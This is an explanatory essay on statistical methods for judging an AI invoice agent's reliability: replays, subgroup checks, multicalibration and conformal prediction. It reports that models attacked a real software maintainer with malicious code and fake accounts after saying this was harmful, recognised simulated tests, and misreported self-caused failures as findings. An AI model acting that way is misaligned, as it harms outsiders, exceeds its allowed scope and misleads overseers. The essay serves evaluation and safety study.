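Replaying an agent avoids several of these difficulties. If the wholesaler restores everything the agent can read or remember, nothing carries over from one run to the next, so the runs need no washout between them. They can take place at the same time, and the clerks can judge them without knowing which version of the case each run used.

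Suppose the clerks agree that paying the olive-oil invoice in full would be a serious error. The wholesaler runs the saved case 20 times, and the agent pays in full 6 times. The wholesaler then deletes the Easter threat, including every later email that quotes it, and runs the case another 20 times, and the agent pays in full only once.

The threat seems to matter, but the evidence is not yet strong. Seven of the 40 runs were bad. If the threat had no effect, chance alone would put at least 6 of those 7 in the same group about 9% of the time (the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test). To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true rates of bad runs are 30% and 5%, the wholesaler needs about 43 runs of each version. It should fix that number beforehand and start over with new runs, because adding runs until the p-value drops below 0.05 would produce too many false alarms.

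More runs make the answer about this dispute more precise, but it still counts as only one case in the agent's overall error rate.

### How consistent agents are

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated tasks this way with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants involving web browsing and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. It left out the other 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because they contained errors such as wrong answer keys.

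Each model attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, or changed details such as date formats and data field names. Where they could, they turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and the load on the provider's servers.

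Their measure of outcome consistency starts from p, the share of runs of a task that succeed. The variance of a success-or-failure outcome is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)².

| Successes in five runs | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

An agent that fails every time therefore scores 1, the same as an agent that always succeeds. This is deliberate, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that does not depend on accuracy, but the score is of little use without the success rate. With only five runs, the score also overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. An agent with a 50% chance of success has a true consistency of 0 but scores 0.2 on average, because some sets of five runs have far more successes than failures, or the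 reverse, by chance.

Outcome consistency was low across the models, with agents often failing tasks they had solved on another attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures and format changes well, but some were sensitive to simple rewording. Over the two years, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. On τ-bench, the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund, which is a concern because the invoice agent does similar work.

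The measure of robustness to rewording is less suited to a single case. It divides accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, so an agent that fails some tasks after rewording still gets a perfect score if it passes an equal number that it had failed before. The wholesaler should compare the outcomes of the original and reworded versions of each dispute.

### Replays of a real incident

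The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used replays to investigate an incident in its own testing. In July 2026 it gave several models a cybersecurity challenge with access to the live internet. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 runs were by Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, which had 43 runs in total. At that rate, there is about a 31% chance that five runs would include no unsanctioned action.

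In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. The model had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. The investigators wanted to know whether it would have stopped with better information.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the replays. During long tasks, an agent's earlier work is condensed into a summary from which it continues. The investigators produced such a summary for the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary and added 0 to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that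 the internet was real. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for a total of 225 runs. A simulator without internet access supplied the responses to the model's actions. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

About four of the clarifications were enough for the model to answer, more often than not, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But its behavior did not change, and even with all 16 it continued the attack in all 25 runs. These counts include runs in which it only prepared an attack. An explicit section prohibiting attacks cut the count to 3 in 25, though with so few runs, the true rate under that instruction could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

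Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm real people. The size of the gap between answers and actions depended on the question, and the gap was clear in only three models, including Mythos 5, when the investigators asked just whether the maintainer was real. Asking the wholesaler's agent whether it would be wrong to pay is therefore no substitute for running the case and seeing whether it pays.

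What a replay measures also depends on where it starts. These runs began with the attack already under way, and the model carried on from there in 25 out of 25. They don't show how often it would get that far from the beginning. The wholesaler could save the olive-oil dispute both when it arrives and just before the agent pays, and replay it from each point.

### What a replay cannot reproduce

No one can reset the supplier, so if the agent refuses to pay in a replay, a person or another model has to invent the supplier's reply. The further the run departs from the original events, the more of it is invented. Such a run can show how the agent reacts to a given reply, but not whether the real supplier would send it. The wholesaler must also disconnect the real payment system, or its test could pay the invoice 20 times.

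An invented reply can also reveal to the model that the case is a replay, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues left one model, GPT-6 Astra, out of their main replay results because it so often reasoned that its surroundings were simulated.

Even a faithful replay covers only one case. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested the models on 100 invented cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of those runs, Opus 5 in 1% and GPT-5.5 in none, although Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 had frequently continued the attack in the replays. The two tests are not directly comparable, since the replays started mid-attack and counted preparation. Still, nobody could have accurately predicted those two models' attack rates in one test from their results in the other.

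## Checking subgroups and new settings

A replay tests the agent on one dispute, and an overall error rate describes all disputes together. Subgroups fall between the two. Each is a set of cases defined by one or more recorded features, such as all disputes in a foreign currency. A low overall error rate can hide a subgroup where the agent does badly, just as a high overall score can hide a weakness. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the index by 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167. A company choosing a coding agent by the overall score could have picked the weaker one.

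So the wholesaler should look at subgroups. But if it looks at enough of them, some will seem bad purely by luck.

### Aspirin and the star signs

The best-known warning about subgroup results comes from ISIS-2, a 1988 trial of aspirin in more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. SHEU's *astrology aspirin and your heart* recounts that Richard Peto and colleagues, when pressed for subgroup results, agreed but first divided the patients by star sign. Deaths were 9% higher with aspirin among patients born under Gemini or Libra, with a standard deviation of 13 points, so the increase was well within the range of chance. Among patients born under the other ten signs, deaths were 28% lower with aspirin, with a standard deviation of 5 points and a p-value below 0.00001.

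Small groups often give non-significant results even when a drug works, so a significant result for ten star signs and a non-significant one for the other two don't show that aspirin works only for the ten. Averaging the results for the two groups, weighted by precision, gives an overall reduction in deaths of about 23%. If aspirin reduced deaths by 23% among Geminis and Libras too, a group of that size would still produce a significant result only about 42% of the time.

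A better method is to test the gap between the groups. The gap is 9 + 28 = 37 points, and its standard error is √(13² + 5²), or about 14. The groups are therefore about 2.7 standard errors apart (p ≈ 0.008), which looks like good evidence that star signs matter.

The remaining problem is that the two signs were paired after the results were seen. Gemini and Libra are not adjacent in the calendar, and nobody would have paired them beforehand. There are 66 ways to choose two signs from twelve. If aspirin worked equally well for everyone and each sign had the same number of patients, the worst-looking pair would still lie about 2.1 standard errors from the rest on average, so a gap of 2.7 is unremarkable.

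The same thing happens with separate tests. If the agent does equally well everywhere and the wholesaler makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Lowering the significance threshold for each comparison to 0.25% brings the overall chance of at least one false alarm back to about 5%, but it also makes a real failure in a subgroup harder to detect.

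### What trial statisticians do about it

The main safeguard in clinical trials is to name a few subgroups before seeing any results. The analysis plan for a 2026 trial of blood pressure targets in intensive care, *Protocolized Evaluation of Permissive Blood Pressure Targets Versus Usual Care (PRESSURE)*, names four variables: age, infection, other illnesses, and a score for how severe the patient's condition is. For each, the statisticians will run a test of interaction to check whether the treatment's effect differs between groups.

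The same test is useful when the wholesaler upgrades its agent. Suppose it tries the old and new versions on separate samples of 450 disputes and counts mistakes of any size:

| Disputes | Old version | New version | Improvement | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In pounds (420 for each version) | 42 mistakes (10%) | 21 mistakes (5%) | 5 points | 0.006 |
| In a foreign currency (30 for each version) | 3 mistakes (10%) | 3 mistakes (10%) | 0 points | 1 |

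The data are too imprecise to show whether the upgrade helps foreign-currency disputes less than the other group, even though foreign-currency disputes showed no apparent improvement. The difference between the two improvements is 5 points with a standard error of 8, which gives a p-value of about 0.53. The data are compatible with an upgrade that helps both groups equally, and also with one that makes foreign-currency disputes much worse.

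Testing whether an effect differs between two groups (a test of interaction) takes many more cases than testing the overall effect. Suppose the estimate of an effect from all the cases has variance V. The estimate from each half of the cases has variance 2V, so the difference between the halves has variance 4V. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many cases, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many. The variance is higher still when the groups are uneven. If one group makes up a share q of the cases, the difference has variance V/[q(1 − q)], which is about 16V for foreign-currency disputes, since they make up one in fifteen cases.

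Stefan Schandelmaier and colleagues developed ICEMAN, an instrument for judging how far to believe a claimed subgroup effect. For a randomised trial it has five core questions, including the three quoted in *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* on direction, prior evidence and chance:

- Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference beforehand?
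- Does earlier evidence support it?
- Does a test of interaction make chance an unlikely explanation?
- Did they test only a few subgroups, or allow for the number they tested?
- If the feature is a continuous quantity, such as age, did they avoid arbitrary cut-off points?

Researchers often break the rule about cut-off points. *Nonlinear effects and effect modification at the participant-level in IPD meta-analysis* cites a review of cancer research in which every meta-analysis that used a continuous variable split it into categories. The wholesaler could make the same mistake by trying several definitions of a "large" invoice and reporting the one with the worst error rate.

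*Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)* has an older list of eleven criteria, which also includes whether the effect is independent of other subgroup effects. If most foreign-currency invoices are also large, the agent's trouble with them may come from their size rather than the currency.

Reviewers use their answers to the ICEMAN questions to rate a subgroup claim's credibility from very low to high. A low rating does not show that the groups are alike. *Effectiveness of dual active ingredient insecticide-treated nets in preventing malaria* found no credible difference in the nets' effectiveness between mosquito species (p = 0.88), but noted that ICEMAN is not meant to rule out a true difference.

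This matters more for an agent than for a drug. In medicine, a false subgroup finding can deny patients a treatment that works, so scepticism is a sensible default. If the wholesaler wrongly suspects that its agent mishandles foreign-currency disputes, its clerks handle some extra files for a few months, whereas wrongly trusting the agent with those disputes lets bad payments continue. The wholesaler can reasonably restrict the agent on weak evidence while asking for strong evidence before it declares a subgroup safe.

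The PATH statement, guidance on varying treatment effects that a panel of experts published in 2020, recommends grouping patients by their predicted risk without the treatment over grouping them by one feature at a time. The analyst combines age, sex and other features into a prediction of each patient's risk, then compares the treatment's benefit at different levels of risk. We can expect the benefit to vary even if the treatment reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. A drug that cuts the risk of death by a fifth saves one patient in 100 if the risk is 5%, and six in 100 if it is 30%. The severity score in the blood pressure trial is a prediction of this type.

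For the invoice agent, the matching quantity is the predicted chance that the agent will get a dispute wrong. The wholesaler could fit a simple model to an earlier version's mistakes and use it to sort the 300 test disputes into three bands of 100, from easy to hard. If the agent makes no serious errors in the hard band, the upper bound on its serious error rate there is about 3%. This method replaces ten comparisons with one and uses all the features at once, but it will miss a group that the model misclassifies as easy.

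### How quickly the cases run out

Suppose 20 of the 300 test disputes are in a foreign currency and the agent makes no serious error on any of them. The zero-failure bound is 1% for the whole test but 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, for this subgroup. To be 95% confident in the bounds for ten such subgroups at once, the wholesaler has to use 99.5% confidence for each, which raises the bound to 23%.

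Combining features leaves far fewer cases in each subgroup. Ten yes/no features make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells. Even if the 300 disputes were spread as evenly as possible, 724 cells would be empty and the rest would hold one dispute each. Filling every cell with the 299 clean cases needed for a 1% bound would take about 306,000 disputes, or 102 years of the wholesaler's trade.

Partial pooling, which helped with patients who had little data of their own, is risky for checking subgroups. It pulls a small group's estimated error rate towards the average for all groups, so it understates a failing group's error rate most when the group has few cases. Conformal prediction can also be applied to each group separately, but small groups have too few cases for that too.

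A more modest aim is to check groups defined by one or two features. Ten yes/no features give 20 groups defined by one feature and 180 defined by two, or 200 in all. If each feature splits the disputes evenly, a group defined by two features holds about 75 of the 300 disputes. The groups overlap, and there are too many to examine one by one without false alarms. Multicalibration is a method for handling many overlapping groups like these.

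### Multicalibration

A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. Among disputes where it gives the agent a 10% chance of error, the agent should be wrong about 10% of the time. A predictor can be calibrated over all disputes and still be far off for a particular group. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced a stronger requirement:

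- A predictor is α-calibrated on a group S if, leaving aside at most a fraction α of the group, the cases with prediction v have an average true probability within α of v.
- It is α-multicalibrated on a collection of groups if it is α-calibrated on every group in the collection at once.

The groups may overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues were mainly concerned with discrimination. For example, a lender's model might give everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan. That estimate would be right on average for the community but too low for the members who could easily repay.

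The simplest version of their algorithm works like this:

1. Start with the same prediction for every case.
2. For each group on the list, compare the average prediction with the actual rate.
3. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, shift every prediction in that group by the difference.
4. Go through the list again until no group is off.

The repetition is necessary because correcting the estimates for one group can make the estimates for another inaccurate. Suppose the wholesaler has 1,000 past disputes and starts by estimating a 2% chance that the agent erred on each. Its list has two groups, foreign-currency disputes and disputes with conflicting delivery notes. The agent was wrong in 15% of the disputes in each group.

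| Disputes | Actual error rate | Starting prediction | After correcting foreign currency | After correcting conflicting notes | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features (100) | 26% | 2% | 15% | 21.5% | 19.3% |
| Foreign currency only (100) | 4% | 2% | 15% | 15% | 10.7% |
| Conflicting notes only (100) | 4% | 2% | 2% | 8.5% | 10.7% |
| Neither (700) | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

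The final predictions average 15% in each of the two groups, as they should, but they are too low for disputes with both features and too high for those with only one. Testing for full multicalibration would reveal this, because it involves checking each group separately at each predicted value. The foreign-currency disputes predicted at 19.3% are those that also have conflicting notes, and the agent was wrong in 26% of them.

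The process must end because each correction reduces the squared error between the predictions and the true rates. In the simple version, it takes at most on the order of 1/(α²γ) corrections, where γ is the share of the population in the smallest group on the list.

The guarantee covers every listed group that is large enough. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest listing all groups that a simple rule can pick out, such as a combination of four features. The guarantee does not cover groups that depend on information missing from the files, or a population that differs from the one that supplied the data. It also applies to the predictor, not the agent. The wholesaler can use a multicalibrated predictor to learn that the agent gets a quarter of the disputes in some group wrong, but the predictor does not make the agent more accurate.

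The cost in data depends much more on the precision required than on the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed is at most of the order of

log(number of groups) / (α^(11/2) γ^(3/2)).

Doubling the number of groups from 200 to 400 raises the number of cases required by about 13%. Halving the smallest group size γ multiplies it by 2.8, and halving the tolerance α multiplies it by 45. For 200 groups, with α and γ both at 0.1, the formula gives about 50 million cases before any constant factor. This is a worst-case bound, and real data may need far fewer, but a firm with 3,000 disputes a year can't use the bound to show that it has enough cases.

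The method at least doesn't reduce accuracy much. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that one can correct any existing predictor this way without increasing its average squared error by more than 6α, and that large corrections make it more accurate.

In 2024, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues used multicalibration to estimate how likely a language model's answer is to be correct. Prompts don't come with recorded features, so the researchers grouped them by clustering similar prompts and by having the model answer yes-or-no questions about each one. The wholesaler could group its files the same way, with questions such as whether the supplier makes a threat or whether two documents contradict each other. Multicalibration isn't always worth the effort, since Hansen and colleagues found in the same year that predictors that were already well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated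 on subgroups too.

### When two predictors disagree about one dispute

Two predictors can both pass these checks and still give the olive-oil dispute very different chances of error. The reconciliation procedure described earlier uses a disagreement between two models to show that at least one is wrong, then corrects it. This reduces the number of such cases but cannot eliminate them. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) consider what to say to Kasey, who is among the 1% of people for whom two models' predictions differ by more than one percentage point.

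They answer that an institution can practically treat people in this position differently because there are few of them. It can send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is more favourable to them. If the wholesaler's two predictors disagreed on 5% of disputes, a clerk would have about 150 to settle a year, or three a week.

The procedure stops as soon as the predictors agree, and Roth and colleagues point out that this may happen well before their predictions are correct. For example, two predictors trained on the same files could both fail to account for threats and wrongly agree that the olive-oil dispute is easy.

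Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tested the procedure on five public datasets, including records of criminal defendants and German loan applicants. They built pairs of models with similar accuracy but conflicting predictions, and found that the procedure quickly made the models in each pair almost identical.

Behzad and colleagues also used reconciliation to combine more than two models, which helps with subgroups. Suppose the agent is wrong in 15% of foreign-currency disputes, and one predictor estimates this rate correctly while two others estimate 2%. Averaging the three gives 6.3%, whereas reconciliation corrects the two that are wrong. They show that one predictor that is accurate for a minority group is enough to correct the others, provided that the group is large enough to measure.

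### Groups that nobody recorded

All these methods need someone to define the groups. But a category can contain a failing group that the files don't label, a problem medical imaging researchers call hidden stratification. In a well-known example from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in 2020, a model that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays did much worse on patients who did not yet have a chest drain. Drains treat collapsed lungs, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. The dataset labelled the X-rays by disease but didn't record who had a drain.

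The wholesaler's ledger might record the supplier, the amount and the type of dispute, but not whether the supplier made a threat. One way to look for groups that the ledger doesn't record is to convert each file into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, cluster files with similar numbers, and see where the agent's mistakes are concentrated. A person then reads the files in the worst cluster and tries to identify what they have in common.

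This also searches many groups, so it can mislead in the same way as the star signs. Suppose the agent makes mistakes in 5% of disputes, at random, and the wholesaler divides the 300 disputes into 30 clusters of ten. There is a 29% chance that at least one cluster contains three or more mistakes, an apparent error rate of at least 30%. Someone who reads that cluster's ten files will probably find something they share.

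The remedy is to write down a description of the suspect group and test the agent on new disputes that fit it. Twenty such disputes will contain four or more mistakes 89% of the time if the true error rate in the group is 30%, but only 2% of the time if it is 5%. A group that makes up one-thirtieth of the trade supplies about 100 disputes a year, so collecting 20 would take about ten weeks. Meanwhile, a clerk can handle that group's disputes, with the agent's decisions recorded but not carried out.

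Drug developers have learned to insist on this step. In a panel discussion at the *14th Annual University of Pennsylvania Conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, one speaker reported seeing several subgroups look promising in exploratory trials and then fail in later ones.

Clustering can find a group only if something in the files distinguishes it, and new data from the same files will not remove this limit. If the agent does badly with suppliers who are close to bankruptcy, and nothing in their letters shows that they are, its mistakes will look random.

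### From one setting to another

Even a fully successful subgroup check can give the wholesaler little evidence about how the system will perform at a new depot or in a new country. For example, the schizophrenia models that Konigorski and colleagues cite had an AUC above 0.70 within a trial but only about 0.50 in others. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above one who did not. Adam Chekroud of Yale and colleagues published the study in 2024 as *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, using data from five international randomised trials of antipsychotic drugs.

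Researchers usually test such a model by splitting one study at random, building the model on one part and testing it on the other, according to Inside Precision Medicine's report on the work. A random split makes the two parts exchangeable, so the model can do well by learning peculiarities of that trial, such as how its doctors chose or assessed patients. Those peculiarities differ in other trials. Training on pooled data from several trials did not improve the predictions, according to the University of Cologne, where some of the researchers behind the work were based.

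The wholesaler can make the test harder by holding out whole settings instead of random disputes. It could adjust the agent's instructions using disputes from four depots and test it on the fifth, or use last year's disputes and test it on this year's. When the claim is about settings where the agent has not yet worked, each setting counts as one case, however many disputes it contains. Suppose the agent does well at five depots chosen at random from a large chain. The zero-failure bound for five cases is 45%, so the agent could still do badly at nearly half of the other depots. If managers picked the five depots for convenience, the evidence is even weaker.

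Epoch AI's tests on its own work show a similar gap between benchmark results and performance in a particular workplace. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

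The 65% is the share of the grading criteria that the work met, averaged over tasks, but Hong and colleagues say that the work on every task would have been rejected or revised if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

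The next month, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index.

A test like this can rank models only roughly, because a single employer has a limited number of kinds of task. With 11 tasks, if the difference between two models' scores had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the 95% interval for their average difference would extend about 13 points either way. The results also concern Epoch's work, so they are weak evidence about which model would settle invoices better. To find that out, the wholesaler would have to run both models on a sample of its own disputes and have its clerks grade the decisions without knowing which model made them.

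## What conformal prediction guarantees about one output

Error rates and subgroup checks describe sets of disputes, whereas conformal prediction attaches a stated rate to a single output, such as "the supplier is owed between £3,450 and £4,150, at 90%". This makes it tempting to use on a case with no precedent. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, 2026). It assumes only that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable.

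### From 99 past disputes to one interval

Suppose the wholesaler has a model that reads a dispute's file and estimates how much the supplier is owed. It also has 99 past disputes for which clerks have worked out the correct amount, and it did not use them to build the model. These 99 are the calibration set. Split conformal prediction, which Deliu and Liseo (2025) call the most popular version in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, then takes five steps:

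1. Run the model on the 99 disputes and record the size of each error. If the model estimates £900 and the supplier was owed £1,000, the error is £100.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a target, here 90%, and find the matching rank: (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. For n calibration cases and a tolerated miss rate α, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Take the error at that rank. Say the 90th smallest is £350.
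5. For a new dispute, report the model's estimate plus or minus £350. If the estimate for the olive oil is £3,800, the interval runs from £3,450 to £4,150, just short of the full £4,180.

The proof compares the new dispute's error with the other 99. Nobody knows the new error yet, but if the 100 disputes are exchangeable, its rank among the 100 errors is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. The interval contains the correct amount exactly when the new error is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99, which means its rank is 90 or lower. The chance of that is 90 in 100, and ties can only raise it.

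The calibration disputes must be held out of training. A model's errors on disputes it was trained on tend to be unusually small, so the new dispute would not be exchangeable with those disputes. Full conformal prediction, the original version, avoids holding out data by refitting the model for every candidate amount, but this is rarely practical with a large model.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's quality. A model that answered "£2,000" to every dispute would get the same 90% coverage, with intervals too wide to use. A very small calibration set can also make the intervals too wide. With nine disputes, the rule uses the largest error. With eight, it requires a ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the only valid interval is an unlimited one.

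The method also handles choices between actions. The score is then 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the output is the set of all answers that score below the threshold. The set might contain only "pay" for one dispute, and both "pay" and "refuse" for another.

### What the 90% averages over

The guarantee is that

P(the interval contains the correct amount) ≥ 1 − α,

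where the probability covers the drawing of the calibration disputes and the new dispute together. It describes the procedure before anyone knows which dispute will arrive. The wholesaler's manager might look at the olive-oil interval and conclude that there is at most a 10% chance that the supplier is owed the full £4,180. The guarantee does not support that conclusion.

Suppose 90% of disputes are of familiar kinds, and the intervals contain the correct amount in 95% of them. The other 10% are unfamiliar, and there the intervals succeed only 45% of the time. The overall rate is

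0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 45% = 85.5% + 4.5% = 90%.

The guarantee holds, yet for an unfamiliar dispute the interval is wrong more often than right. This is expected when every dispute gets the same £350 margin, because a margin that suits the average dispute is too wide for easy ones and too narrow for hard ones. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) warns that sets can reach 90% coverage overall by covering only the straightforward cases.

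Sets of answers have the same weakness. Suppose half the disputes get a set with one answer, which is right 84% of the time, and the other half get a set with two answers, which includes the right one 96% of the time. On average, the sets include the right answer 90% of the time, but an agent that acted only when the set contained one answer would be wrong in 16% of the disputes it settled.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows how uneven coverage can be. If the average miss rate is at most α, at most a share δ of cases can have coverage below 1 − α/δ. With a 90% target, coverage can be below 80% for at most half of the disputes, and below 50% for at most a fifth. For a tenth of the disputes, the bound falls to zero, so the guarantee allows intervals that always miss in one dispute out of ten, and the olive-oil dispute could be one of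 those.

### One calibration set, used for months

The 90% is also an average over calibration sets, as if the wholesaler collected 99 fresh disputes before every new one. In practice, the wholesaler would calibrate once and then use the same £350 margin for months. If the 99 disputes happened to be easy, the margin would be too small that whole time.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. They used a model that sorts images of colon tissue into nine types, set a 90% coverage target, and calibrated the model repeatedly on sets of different sizes. With 10 calibration cases, 19% of the sets gave coverage below 85%. With 200 cases, this shortfall disappeared.

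The 19% is close to the theoretical value. With 10 cases, the rule selects the largest of the 10 errors. Coverage falls below 85% if all 10 errors lie in the lowest 85% of the error distribution, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

Vovk proved a general version in 2012. For one fixed calibration set of n independent cases, coverage is at least 1 − α − ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where

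δ = P[Binomial(n, α + ε) ≤ α(n + 1) − 1].

The table applies the formula to a 90% target and a tolerance ε of 5 points.

| Calibration cases | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20% |
| 50 | 11% |
| 99 | 6% |
| 200 | 1.5% |

If the wholesaler wants more certainty, it can choose a higher rank. With the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th, its 99 disputes have about a 97.5% chance of giving coverage of at least 90%. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026), which deals with cars that keep their distance automatically, gives a simpler rule. Raising the target level by √(ln(1/β)/(2n)) gives confidence 1 − β that coverage meets the original target. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, this rule needs at least 150 cases, while the exact calculation needs only 29.

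Kladny and colleagues conclude that guarantees for a fixed calibration set become useful only when the set is very large, but the size needed depends on the tolerance. A few hundred disputes are enough to stay within 5 points of the target, while staying within 1 point with 95% confidence takes about 2,600, most of a year's disputes for the wholesaler. Duchi is more optimistic. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives new arguments that split conformal methods come close to the target with high probability for the calibration set in hand. Here too, related disputes, such as ten from one supplier, count for less than independent ones. Even with a fixed calibration set, the guarantee is an average over new disputes.

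### Why no method can do it case by case

A manager deciding about the olive oil would like a conditional guarantee: that for every exact case x, whatever process generates the disputes,

P(the interval contains the correct amount | the case is x) ≥ 1 − α.

Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that a method can achieve this only by giving useless intervals. If the amount has no upper limit, the interval for a case that never recurs must be infinitely wide on average. If the amount has a limit, the interval must cover at least 90% of the possible range on average. The supplier is owed between £0 and £4,180, so the interval would be at least £3,762 wide on average. The wholesaler could do equally well without reading the file, by reporting the full range nine times out of ten and an empty set otherwise.

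Tibshirani and colleagues derive the result from the theory of hypothesis testing. In outline:

1. Choose an exact case, x₀, that has zero probability of turning up among the past disputes.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical except in case x₀, where the correct amount is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £4,180.
3. Since x₀ never appears in the past data, both worlds produce the same data. The method therefore gives the same intervals for x₀ in both.
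4. The method must keep its guarantee in the second world too. There, the chance that an interval contains the correct amount equals the share of the range that it covers, so it must cover at least 90% of the range on average.
5. The intervals are the same in the real world, so they must be that wide there as well.

In the theorem, x₀ is a non-atom point, which means a case with zero probability of exact repetition. Any dispute described in full detail meets this condition. The wholesaler can still have its 90% guarantee for late deliveries as a class, because a dispute described only as "a late delivery" can repeat exactly.

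The interval must be nearly as wide for a case that recurs only rarely. If the exact case has probability p, the two worlds produce different data with probability at most np, so the share of the range that the interval must cover falls by at most np. For a case that turns up once in 1,000 disputes, an interval calibrated on 99 disputes would still cover at least 80% of the range.

A weaker guarantee would be 90% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of disputes, including subgroups nobody has thought of. A crude method achieves this by raising the overall coverage target to 99.5%. If the intervals miss in only 0.5% of all disputes, they can miss in at most 10% of a group that makes up 5%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) showed that no assumption-free method can do meaningfully better than this.

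These results all concern methods that assume nothing about how the outcome depends on the case. Tibshirani and colleagues give the textbook exception, in which the amount owed is a linear function of the case's features plus bell-curve noise with the same spread everywhere. The ordinary regression interval then has exactly 90% coverage for each case. Past disputes are informative about x₀ because the same formula applies to them and to x₀. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) obtains a bound for one exact case from a milder assumption, roughly that the distribution of outcomes changes gradually near that case.

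Such assumptions are reasonable for blood pressure but harder to defend for contracts, where one detail can reverse the right decision, as with the onions in Anthropic's shop.

### What the partial repairs cost

The simplest fix is to calibrate each group separately. If the wholesaler can tell familiar disputes from unfamiliar ones, it can compute a margin for each group and have 90% coverage in both. This requires enough data in each group, and the intervals for unfamiliar disputes will be wider. With 20 foreign-currency disputes, the margin is the 19th smallest error, and there is a 7% chance that coverage in that group is below 80%. Groups with fewer than nine disputes get unlimited intervals, so the disputes can't be divided too finely.

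Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, allow groups to overlap, in the same spirit as multicalibration. The user chooses a class of functions f, each of which gives some cases more weight than others, and the method aims for

E[f(X) × (C − (1 − α))] = 0 for every f in the class,

where X is the case, and C is 1 if the interval contains the correct amount and 0 if not. If the class contains only constants, this is the ordinary marginal guarantee. If it contained every possible function, it would be the impossible conditional one. In between, the threshold varies with the chosen features instead of being a single £350.

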